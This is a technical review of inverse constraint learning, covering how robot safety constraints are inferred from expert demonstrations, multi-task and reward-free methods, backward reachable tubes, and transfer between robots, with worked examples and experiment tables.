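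The two earliest methods also need the dynamics. The neural methods need either a simulator to train in or enough recordings to build a model that stays accurate slightly off the expert's path.

A person also limits which constraints the learner can find by choosing a grid of cells, a list of features or the inputs of a neural network. If the owner avoids a rug because it is fragile, a network that receives only the robot's position can learn to avoid that part of the floor but cannot represent fragility. Anwar and colleagues also assume that the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action. Their network could not learn the rule that lava is forbidden until the agent has visited water, unless somebody had added the visit to the state.

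A person also has to choose the budget, because demonstrations alone can't determine it. If every cost and the budget double, the same policies are permitted, so demonstrations can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Anwar and colleagues avoid the question by considering only hard constraints, with a budget as close to zero as training allows. People also set the stopping threshold, the sparsity weight and, in CF-KKT, several weights that have to be adjusted for each environment. All of these settings affect how much safe behaviour the learned constraint forbids.

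The experts in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues were trained policies rather than people. The highway traffic came from recordings of real cars, but nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obeyed, so there would have been no correct answer to compare with. The researchers instead wrote a cost function for each task and used it to train an expert with a Lagrange multiplier, to discard any demonstration that broke the rule, and to score the learned policies. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it limits the benchmark to constraints that somebody had already written down. The walkers and the simulator drivers were real people, though in both cases the researchers knew where the obstacle was.

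## How many tasks must the experts show?

In the kitchen example, the owner drove round the sofa every time, so the recordings could not show whether the hall was forbidden or just too long. More trips to the kitchen won't help if the owner always takes the best permitted route, because that route never uses the hall. An expert shows that a place is permitted by going there, and giving up reward to avoid a place is evidence that it is forbidden. If two constraints differ only in places the expert neither visits nor gives up reward to avoid, they explain the recordings equally well.

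Liu and colleagues give an example in which three different forbidden regions all explain the same path across a room. A sparsity penalty or a stopping threshold makes the learner pick one of these regions, but that region is no more likely to be correct as a result.

A second task can supply the missing evidence. If the owner also steers the robot through the hall to clean it, one recording shows that the hall is permitted. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a neural-network version that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

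### One constraint and a policy for each task

Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They assume that the reward for each task is known and that all tasks share the same constraint and dynamics.

They treat the problem as a game between a constraint player and a set of policies, one for each of the $K$ tasks. Each policy tries to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint. The constraint player looks for a cost function $c$ that charges the policies as much as possible and the experts as little as possible. It maximises

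$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[J(\pi^k,c)-J(\pi_E^k,c)\bigr],$$

where $J(\pi^k,c)$ is the expected total cost of the policy for task $k$ and $J(\pi_E^k,c)$ is that of the expert. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate cost function under which any of the experts would exceed a budget of zero.
2. Train a policy for each task under the current cost function, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each task.
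3. Choose the remaining candidate with the largest difference between policies and experts, added up over all tasks and all rounds so far. A regularisation term keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the cost function that does best on validation data.

Step 3 includes earlier rounds because the policies soon stop driving past the television. If the constraint player used only the latest policies, it could stop forbidding that route.

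Recordings of several tasks can prevent needless bans, such as one on the hall. Reinforcement learning often rewards a policy for staying slightly random, so suppose the kitchen policy still takes the hall on 2% of its trips, while the owner never does. If the recordings cover only this task, the constraint player gains 0.02 by forbidding the hall, and it gains in the same way by forbidding everything else the owner didn't do. If the recordings also show the owner cleaning the hall, a ban on the hall would put the owner over budget, so step 1 removes the ban.

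Costs in this formulation range from −1 to 1. A budget of zero is therefore not a hard constraint, because steps with negative costs can offset unsafe ones.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that one of the learned cost functions leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds of training. The proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates and the expert to be safe, but not necessarily optimal. The learned constraint may still be wrong about the hall, but this does no harm until the robot has a reason to go there.

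### What exact recovery would take

The robot would need to know the whole constraint to be sure of behaving safely under any new reward. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has 400 combinations of state and action. One can describe a policy by 400 numbers, the share of time it spends on each combination, and a cost function by another 400, the cost of each combination. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the policy's average cost.

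The policies that exactly use up the budget lie on a flat boundary in this 400-dimensional space, with the safe policies on one side. Two points fix a line and three fix a plane, and Kim and colleagues similarly require as many experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 in this grid. The experts must all be optimal and distinct, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Each must also be able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint, because an expert whose highest-reward route is already safe does not help locate the boundary.

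Their lemma is slightly wrong as printed. It identifies the constraint as the only cost function, up to scale, under which all these experts have the same total cost. A cost function that assigns the same cost to every step also has this property, because every episode has the same number of steps. Excluding that case requires also using the fact that the experts' total cost equals the budget of zero.

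The figure of 400 experts applies when the cost of each action in each state could be any number. Chou and colleagues used only four demonstrations to narrow the possible maps of a 25-cell grid to three. Each cell in that grid was either safe or unsafe, so one demonstration could rule out a huge number of maps.

Knowing the form of the constraint helps for the same reason. In two experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues allowed only cost functions that were linear in the robot's speed or position, and one task was then enough to recover the true limit almost exactly. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the recovered limit was less accurate, though the learned policy was as safe as the experts and earned more reward.

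### What it takes to do well on average

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strict a goal, because the constraint needs to be right only where future rewards will lead the robot. Their weaker condition treats tasks as random draws from a distribution, such as the jobs that owners typically give a cleaning robot. For each candidate cost function, they want to estimate how much more the trained policies would cost than the experts, averaged over that whole distribution. With the constants from their proof filled in, the number of tasks $K$ must satisfy

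$$K\ge\frac{2T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

- $N$ is the number of candidate cost functions. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that a bad one fits the demonstrated tasks by luck. The logarithm keeps this effect small.
- $\delta$ is the permitted probability that an estimate is further off than promised. It is also inside the logarithm, so extra confidence is cheap.
- $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The difference in cost between a policy and an expert can be as large as $2T$, so a single unusual task can distort the average more when episodes are long.
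- $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the estimated difference. Halving it requires four times as many tasks.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, there are a million candidates, $\delta$ is 5% and $\epsilon$ is 10. The robot then needs about 3,500 tasks. With a billion candidates it would need only about 4,900, but with a million candidates and $\epsilon$ reduced to 5, it would need 14,000.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint is nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks and collects nearly as much reward. As printed, the theorem allows an excess cost of $3\epsilon T$, plus a term that shrinks with training. In the example, $3\epsilon T$ is 3,000, even though an episode can cost at most 100. The proof seems to support a much tighter bound.

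The guarantee also holds only on average, and only for tasks from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. If the owner demonstrates only floor cleaning, the guarantee doesn't cover watering plants on a shelf. The robot could also do well on average and still be dangerous in one rare job.

### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a version of AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. They let the robot pass through walls at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks used the same walls, but each had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. The robot started at the top left or bottom left. The learner received the experts' trajectories and the reward for each goal, but not the cost of touching a wall.

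After one round of training, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks. With more rounds, the learned constraint came to resemble the true maze. To draw the learned constraint, the researchers divided the maze into a 10-by-10 grid, averaged the network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and marked a wall wherever the average exceeded 0.5.

A network trained on one task produced a much worse map, with nonexistent walls that would have blocked the robot from completing more than half the tasks. When ten networks were trained separately, one for each task, neither the average nor the maximum of their outputs gave a reasonable map.

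This is probably because each network was trained on only one expert's demonstrations. Suppose two of the ten experts use a certain corridor. The other eight experts' networks have no demonstrations there, so any of them may mark it as a wall. Taking the maximum blocks the corridor if even one network does this, and averaging blocks it if most of them do. Averaging can also erase a real wall that only a few tasks gave the robot a reason to cross. A single network trained on all ten tasks also learns from the two trips through the corridor, which are evidence against a wall there.

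The experiment used ten tasks, far fewer than the thousands in the theoretical example, so the theory doesn't explain why it worked so well. The maze was a favourable case because its walls are simple shapes and the ten routes together covered much of the floor. The researchers also made the search easier by planning routes on a grid and using pre-trained controllers to walk in each direction. They tested the policies on the same ten goals that the experts had demonstrated, so the map's accuracy is only indirect evidence that it can be reused for a new goal.

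In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), other researchers use the method as a step towards learning control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine within a set of safe states.

### Mixing demonstrations when the rewards are unknown

Kim and colleagues' method needs the reward for every task. For driving, this would mean knowing how much each driver values speed, comfort and a particular route. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the need for known rewards with CoCoRL, a method that needs only safe demonstrations.

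A person first chooses features that could matter for safety, such as how close a car is to others. The method describes each expert policy $\pi_i^*$ by its expected discounted totals of these features, $\mathbf f(\pi_i^*)$. It assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features. A mixture of two safe policies then has a cost between theirs, so it is safe as well. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose totals are a mixture of the demonstrated ones:

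$$\mathcal S=\Bigl\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i^*),\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Bigr\}.$$

Suppose the features are the number of steps the cleaning robot spends near the television, $x$, and on the rug, $y$, without discounting. In one demonstration, the owner spends 10 steps near the television and none on the rug. In another, the owner spends none near the television and 20 on the rug, and in a third the owner avoids both. These three points form a triangle whose sloping edge is the line $2x+y=20$. The method has in effect produced a cost function that adds 2 for each step near the television and 1 for each step on the rug, with a budget of 20. An ordinary constrained algorithm can use this function with any new reward.

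The inferred constraint may be too strict. If the owner's real rules allow up to 10 steps near the television and, separately, up to 20 on the rug, a robot could safely reach both limits in one episode. That policy is outside the triangle, so CoCoRL forbids it until somebody demonstrates it. Lindner and colleagues prove that this strictness is unavoidable without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the permitted set, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

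The permitted set grows as experts demonstrate more of the corners of the true safe region. In the example, the true region is a rectangle with four corners. Suppose the experts are optimal, rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and the new reward comes from the same distribution as theirs. The robot then has at most a probability $\delta$ of missing the best safe policy after

$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/v)}{\log(1-\delta/v)}$$

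demonstrations, where $v$ is the number of corners. For four corners and $\delta=5\%$, this is 349 demonstrations. For 100 corners it is about 15,000, and the number of corners can rise steeply as a person adds features. Each demonstration here also means a policy's exact average behaviour. With a limited number of recordings of each policy, the safety guarantee becomes approximate.

### Does the robot only replay its experts?

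Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay what experts have already done, so it can't meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. Grid-world experiments by Lindner and colleagues partly support this. As long as the dynamics stayed the same, CoCoRL performed identically to a baseline that stores the demonstrated policies and picks whichever scores highest under the new reward. This is because a reward that is a weighted sum of the features is always highest at a corner of the permitted set, and every corner is a demonstrated policy.

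The objection is too strong when the features leave out part of the robot's behaviour. CoCoRL restricts feature totals, such as the number of steps near the television, so it permits any route with acceptable totals, even if no expert has demonstrated it. A person has to choose the features well for this to generalise usefully.

An experiment in a driving simulator shows that constraints learned from some tasks can transfer to a new one. Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left and right at an intersection, then rewarded the agent for going straight. CoCoRL drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. The replay baseline did much worse because none of its stored policies went straight. When the software could not find a policy within the permitted set, which happened more often when the set was small, it used a default controller that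 stops before the intersection and stays there. This is safe but earns no reward.

Lindner and colleagues also tested three methods that learn rewards or penalties instead of constraints, one of which was given the experts' true rewards. None learned safe policies in the grid worlds. In the driving simulator, their policies usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

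### Why one shared penalty can fail

A proof by Lindner and colleagues explains part of this failure. Suppose a robot has two charging docks, A and B, and may use each for at most half its visits, so it must use them equally. In one task the docks are equally good, and in another B is worth one extra point. The learner tries to explain both tasks with a single penalty added to the reward.

The half-and-half policy is optimal only if both docks are equally good after the penalty. In the task where they are equally good before the penalty, A and B must have the same penalty. In the other task, B's penalty must be one point larger, so no single set of penalties works for both tasks.

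Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their method, because their method gives each task its own Lagrange multiplier. They are right about the two tasks in the proof, where a cost of 1 for using B works with a multiplier of 0 in one task and 1 in the other. But if a third task makes A worth one extra point, the robot needs a penalty on A. Multipliers can't be negative, so one cost function can't discourage B in one task and A in another. The problem then needs two cost functions. Kim and colleagues' method learns only one, while CoCoRL can infer as many as the demonstrations require.

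The choice between the two methods depends mostly on what a person can provide. If the rewards are known and a simulator is available, the multi-task game can permit behaviour that no expert has shown. CoCoRL suits cases where nobody knows the rewards but someone can list the features that matter for safety. More recently, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer both a shared constraint and the individual preferences of experts who pursue different objectives.

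### Asking for the right demonstration

All these counts assume that the tasks arrive by chance. An owner might demonstrate fifty jobs in the living room before one happens to involve the hall. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the learner choose the tasks instead. Its algorithm models the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, picks a start and a goal for which a demonstration should reduce the uncertainty, and updates the model with that demonstration before choosing again. A cleaning robot unsure about the hall could ask its owner to demonstrate a trip whose shortest route goes through it. The hall is permitted if the owner takes that route, and probably forbidden if the owner takes a longer one.

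## Does a learned constraint hold when the reward, the robot or the surroundings change?

Demonstrations show one robot doing selected jobs in one set of rooms. The owner of a cleaning robot will eventually want a different job done, buy a heavier model or move the television. Liu and colleagues expect people to learn a constraint once and reuse it in other environments. Yang and colleagues found in 2021 that earlier methods lacked this ability.

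### A penalty and a ban

When the reward changes, it matters whether the learner has inferred a ban or a penalty. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to the same place. The shorter route passes through a certain state and gives a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids that state and gives 9. The expert always takes the longer route.

A learner that knows these rewards can explain the choice in two ways. The state may be forbidden, or passing through it may carry a penalty that the known reward leaves out. Any penalty above 1 would fit, so suppose the learner settles on 1.5. The two explanations predict the same choice until the longer route becomes less rewarding.

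| | Short route, after the penalty | Long route | Agent with the penalty | Agent with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 8.5 | 9 | Long route | Long route |
| New reward | 8.5 | 8 | Short route | Long route |

The demonstrations showed only that the penalty was larger than 1, but the new reward requires one larger than 2. An agent that treats the state as forbidden doesn't need this number in advance. If it trains with a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier rises past 1 under the original reward and past 2 under the new one. The learned penalty amounts to a cost function multiplied by a weight that was large enough only for the old reward.

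A ban is sometimes the wrong guess. If the owner goes round a rug out of mild dislike, the true penalty may be 1.5, but a robot that has inferred a ban will go round the rug even when the detour loses it 50 points. One recording isn't enough to tell a ban from a penalty, though a ban becomes more plausible if the owner also takes detours that lose many more points. For a television, a ban is the safer assumption.

 

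### The case for learning a corrected reward

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth made a case for the penalty in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Inverse constraint learning has to solve three nested problems, because it searches for a cost function, a multiplier for that cost and a policy that responds to both. As Liu and colleagues describe the alternative, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning recovers the corrected reward

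$$\bar r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda^{*}c(s,a),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the final value of the multiplier. The agent then simply maximises $\bar r$. Nobody has to separate the cost from its price, and training becomes more stable. This is a strong argument for a robot that will do the same job in the same rooms for the rest of its life.

Liu and colleagues accept the gain in stability but use their two routes to show that a corrected reward generalises poorly. One could convert the corrected reward into a constraint afterwards, but recovering $c$ requires $\lambda^*$, and finding $\lambda^*$ amounts to solving the constrained problem that correcting the reward was meant to avoid. They still think the approach deserves more work.

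Their objection is weaker for hard constraints. With a budget of zero, the scale of the cost doesn't matter, so the robot could treat every state with a penalty as forbidden without knowing $\lambda^*$. In practice, though, a neural network rarely outputs a penalty of exactly zero, even for harmless states, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

A ban can also depend on the old reward. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out which cost functions can explain an expert's behaviour while forbidding no more than necessary. For a hard constraint, they all have the form

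$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A_r(s,a),$$

where $\zeta$ is a weight that is never negative and $A_r$ is the reward advantage, measured against the expert's policy. Costs cannot be negative, so the cost is zero wherever the advantage is negative.

In the example, turning onto the short route has an advantage of $10-9=1$, so it can have a cost. If a third route leads across wet paint and earns 4, its advantage is −5 and its inferred cost is zero, although the expert would never drive through paint. If a new reward then makes that route worth 12, the robot will take it. This problem of poor coverage from a single task affects both bans and penalties.

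The advantage also depends on the dynamics, because they determine how much reward an action can lead to. Yue and colleagues bound the difference between the costs inferred in two problems with different dynamics. They use the bound to study errors in an estimated model, but it applies equally to two different robots. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the effect of the difference in dynamics by 198, so it does not rule out a large change in the constraint after a small change in the robot.

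Yue and colleagues exclude states where every action leads to a violation, because no expert policy exists there. Those states become important when the robot changes.

### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

A car that brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. The table gives this distance for two cars driving towards a wall.

| Speed | Car that brakes at 5 m/s² | Car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
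|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

The failure set is the same for both cars and contains only the states in which the car has hit the wall. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the car can no longer avoid it. At 10 metres per second and 15 metres from the wall, the second car is inside its tube, while the first can still stop with 5 metres to spare. (Neither car can steer in this example.)

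A careful driver of the second car will never be 15 metres from the wall at that speed. A learner that watches only this driver cannot tell whether the rule is "do not hit the wall" or "keep 20 metres away at 10 metres per second".

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They show that an expert who maximises reward while avoiding the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who maximises the same reward while avoiding the whole tube. This is because any policy that enters the tube will go on to fail, and any policy that fails has entered the tube, since the failure set is part of it.

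The same reasoning applies to any forbidden region that contains the failure set and lies within the tube, so demonstrations cannot distinguish between these regions. Which one a method returns depends on its selection rule, and a method that favors small constraints might return only part of the tube.

The proof assumes that failure is certain from every state in the tube, but Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst possible disturbances, such as a wind that always blows the robot towards the obstacle. If the wind is random, an expert may cross part of the tube unharmed. An expert may also enter the tube just before a recording ends.

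Their theorem shows when inverse constraint learning returns the whole tube. It considers one round of the method by Kim and colleagues under ideal conditions:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Because of the bonus, it visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert maximises the same sum but obeys the true constraint. The expert therefore visits every state outside the tube and none inside it.
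3. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state.

A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert gets a score of about 0.69. The expert never visits the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the learner forbids the states with an infinite score, it forbids exactly the tube.

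This result needs perfect training and an expert who visits every safe state, though Qadri and colleagues call their other assumptions "fairly mild". The owner of the cleaning robot would have to drive it into every corner at every safe speed. If the owner missed a safe state, its score would also be infinite, and the learner would forbid it along with the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is difficult to guarantee, but point out that demonstrations of many tasks can together provide it.

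Learning the tube has advantages as long as the robot stays the same. The tube marks danger while the robot can still avoid it, which should help a new policy learn from fewer samples. Computing a tube normally requires knowing the failure set, and the calculation becomes difficult for complicated systems, but inverse constraint learning can approximate the tube from safe demonstrations alone. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which makes a good policy easier to find but is harder to transfer than a reward function. A pretrained safety critic has the same advantage and drawback.

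### A simulated car with two sets of controls

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The car's state was its position and heading, and it moved forward at 0.6 by default. An agile version could change this speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5, while the limits for a less agile version were 0.7 for both. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

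The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from the obstacle even against the strongest push. The other car could reverse at only 0.1, so a push could carry it into the obstacle before it had time to steer clear.

For each car, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' method for five rounds. They computed the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of eight million states.

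The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and so was the learned constraint. The learned constraints were not exact, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. They had limited the number of tasks because the method must train a full policy for each one. They also report accuracy scores, but they describe these in the caption as a comparison with the failure set and use them in the text as evidence of a match with the tube. The clearest evidence is therefore the visual resemblance between the learned and computed regions. It supports the theory in a modest test with one obstacle and a state of three numbers.

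### From one robot to another

Qadri and colleagues then consider what happens when a robot trains under a constraint learned from another robot that has the same kinds of controls but is more or less agile. They discuss three cases but run no further experiments.

**From a very agile robot to a less agile one.** A robot that can stop and turn almost instantly has a tube that is practically the same as the failure set, so its constraint forbids little more than hitting the wall. By the lemma, a less agile robot trained under this constraint ends up with the same best policy as it would under its own tube.

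A constraint learned from a less agile robot is too conservative for a more agile one. With 15 metres of clear road ahead, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² could safely drive at 12.2 m/s, but a constraint learned from a car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² limits it to 8.7 m/s. If the more agile car has to start in a state that the constraint forbids, it cannot satisfy the constraint at all.

**From a moderately agile robot to a less agile one.** A lemma by Qadri and colleagues implies that this transfer does not make the new robot too cautious. The moderately agile robot's tube contains the failure set and lies within the less agile robot's tube, so for the less agile robot, avoiding the first tube leads to the same best policies as avoiding the failure set. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the new robot is too cautious in this case also, because it must avoid a set of states that contains its own tube.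 The set does contain the tube, but their lemma implies that the two are equal.

The two cars show why. The constraint learned from the car that brakes at 5 m/s² requires a distance of 10 metres at 10 m/s. A car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² must start braking at 20 metres anyway. When it has slowed to 5 m/s, it still has 5 metres left, and the constraint requires only 2.5 metres. It never comes close to breaking the constraint, so the constraint doesn't restrict how it drives.

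The result is therefore more favourable than Qadri and colleagues suggest, at least for final policies. Transferring a constraint to a less agile robot need not make it over-conservative, but transferring it to a more agile one generally does. This assumes that one robot can do everything the other can. If one brakes better and the other turns better, neither robot's tube contains the other's, and the transferred constraint may forbid safe behaviour in some situations.

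During training, however, the borrowed constraint allows the weaker car to be 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, when a crash is already certain. The car has to learn to brake earlier, either from its own experience or from a model of its dynamics. If it explores on a real road, it may hit the wall several times before it learns this.

### A rule learned from a four-legged robot

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer with the Ant, the simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to go more than three units behind its starting line. They gave the learned constraint to two new agents. One was an Ant with two of its legs disabled, and the other was a simple "point" robot rewarded for moving anticlockwise around a circle with a radius of 10. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden area, so the reward gave the robot a strong incentive to break the rule.

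Both agents reached expert-level performance with the constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' method. The researchers also transferred constraints learned by two alternatives, a plain classifier and the method that adds a learned penalty to the reward. With these constraints, the agents never entered the forbidden area, but they earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, which itself did badly because each test episode ended as soon as it broke the rule. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two alternatives forbade far too much.

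The penalty method's failure is the more interesting one because that method had matched the researchers' own on the original Ant. The researchers took the network it had trained as a penalty and used it as a constraint, roughly the conversion that Liu and colleagues discuss. The network had probably learned to penalise differences between the agent and the expert that were unrelated to the rule. This did no visible harm until the robot or the task changed.

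The success of Anwar and colleagues' method is encouraging, but their experiment avoided most of the difficulty that Qadri and colleagues describe. The rule concerns only position, and the healthy Ant can presumably stop or turn soon after it approaches the line, so its tube is only slightly larger than the failure set. The constraint was also transferred from the healthy Ant to the less agile, damaged one, which is the favourable direction. Anwar and colleagues did not test the reverse.

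The researchers retrained the constraint for the point robot using only the two coordinates of the Ant's horizontal position, because most of the 113 numbers in the Ant's state describe its own body and mean nothing for a point. By choosing those two inputs, they removed most of what ties a constraint to one robot before training began. A constraint on position alone cannot represent a stopping distance that grows with speed.

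Qadri and colleagues observe that research on inverse constraint learning often uses agile systems, which gives the impression that these methods recover the failure set. The use of agile systems may also have made transfer between robots look easier than it is.

### New objects on a tray and new shapes of wall

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, start from a corrected reward and then separate the constraint from the task. Their method, TCL, assumes that the expert's total reward is a sum,

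$$r=r_p+r_c,$$

where $r_p$ rewards progress on the task and $r_c$ penalises unsafe behaviour. It works as follows:

1. A person lists the features that define the task, such as the position of a tray and the position of its goal.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the total reward $r$ from the demonstrations.
3. The software looks for a task reward $r_p$, built only from the listed features, whose policy is as close as possible to the policy for the total reward.
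4. Whatever is left over becomes $r_c$, and the cost function is $c=-r_c$.
5. For a new task, a person specifies a new task reward, and an agent trains on it with a Lagrange multiplier. The limit on the cost is the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations.

The last step sets the cut-off that turns a penalty into a constraint, and it guarantees that the constraint permits everything the experts did. But a single careless action in the recordings could raise the limit for every future task.

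In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had starts and goals similar to those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. A trial counted as a success only if the tray and the object reached the goal with the object still upright.

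TCL had the highest success rates, up to 89.1%. With new objects, it beat the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%, though it isn't clear whether this means percentage points. Several of the methods had performed about equally well when the starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply when the object changed, so testing only on the original task would have missed most of the difference.

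To find the reason, Jang and colleagues measured the correlation between each learned constraint and the true task reward in 100 simple reaching environments. The correlation was close to zero for TCL and high for the other methods. The other methods' constraints had apparently encoded part of the old task, which then interfered with the new one. Exploration methods have a similar problem when they mix the constraint into the policy, but the methods compared with TCL were designed to keep the constraint separate.

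Jang and colleagues changed the surroundings in two more simulations. In one, an agent had to follow a wall at a distance between 0.10 and 0.15, and in the other it had to wipe a curved surface while pressing hard enough. They tested each task on 100 randomly generated curves, and TCL broke the constraints least often in both.

The learned constraint could transfer to a new wall because the agent's state included its distance from the wall. If the state had contained only map coordinates, the constraint would have described the old wall's position. The same applies when the owner moves the television. A constraint against coming within half a metre of the television still protects it after the move, provided that the robot can recognise it. If the robot has instead learned to stay out of one corner of the room, the television is no longer protected and the robot avoids a corner that is now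 safe.

Jang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. They trained an expert for six hours, collected 16 demonstrations with the bar and spent two hours training with the learned constraint. The arm then carried a new T-shaped object without tilting it far. In another task, it moved a ball along a new curved wall. They report both as successes but give no success rates, so the arm's reliability is unclear.

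A person still had to write the new task reward and choose the task features, and the choice of features decides what counts as a constraint. If that person had included the object's tilt, the method could have treated keeping it upright as part of the old task. The experts were also policies trained on hand-written cost functions, which are easy to get wrong. For the real wall, the paper prints a cost of 1 whenever the distance is below 0.11 metres or above 0.09, which is true of every distance, presumably because the two limits were swapped.

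### Describing danger without describing the robot

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. They note that people who expect learned rewards to transfer often assume, without saying so, that the features are of this kind. For the cleaning robot, a suitable feature might be whether it is touching the television, while its speed and braking force would be unsuitable. They add that the new robot must be able to match the expert's behaviour.

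Leaving out speed may not be enough, because the demonstrations can still build the braking distance into the constraint. If a driver always approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and turns away 20 metres before it, a constraint on position alone will forbid the last 20 metres. The forbidden area shrinks towards the wall only if some recordings show the car approaching it slowly, as when somebody parks.

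Using a feature such as "touching the television" also requires some of the manual work that demonstrations were meant to avoid. Somebody has to build a detector for it, and a person who has thought of that feature has already nearly written the cost function.

### Combining constraints from several robots

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. The failure set would stay forbidden because it is in every robot's tube. Some of the extra states, which depend on each robot's limitations, would no longer be forbidden. They propose this for future work and haven't tested it.

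For the two cars, the combined rule at 10 metres per second would be to keep 10 metres from the wall. This is the better car's constraint, so adding the weaker car doesn't change the rule. The method can be more useful when robots have different strengths. A car with good brakes may be able to avoid a crash that a car with good steering could not, and vice versa, so the set of states that both forbid can be smaller than either tube.

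Mistakes in the learned constraints are a bigger worry. If one of ten constraints wrongly permits driving into the television, the combined constraint permits it too, even though the other nine forbid it. In the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, forbidding whatever any of ten networks forbade produced too many walls. Forbidding only what all the constraints forbid risks permitting something dangerous, which is worse for a safety constraint. Requiring most of the robots to agree would be a compromise, though it would also forbid more of the states that are dangerous only for some of them.

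### Barrier functions

A control barrier function can keep a robot safe while another controller pursues the task. It gives each state $x$ a value $B(x)$, which is zero or more in the region where the robot should remain. A safety filter changes the task controller's command as little as possible so that the command $u$ satisfies

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha\bigl(B(x)\bigr)\ge 0.$$

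Here $f$ and $g$ describe the dynamics, and the first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $B$, so the robot may approach the boundary faster when it is farther away.

For a robot that can stop instantly, $B$ can be its distance from an obstacle. With $\alpha(B)=B$, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 0.5 metres away at up to 0.5 metres per second. At the boundary, it must not move any closer. A heavier robot needs a different $B$ because it cannot stop instantly and must start braking before it reaches the boundary.

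*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the fact that demonstrations reveal the tube. The states outside the tube are exactly those in which a robot can remain safe, which is the region a barrier function needs. The method learns a constraint from demonstrations, uses it to label simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural barrier function on those labels. The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels. Each cell gives the percentage of collisions, then the percentage of successes.

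| Task | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car driving at a fixed speed | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor staying off the ground | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

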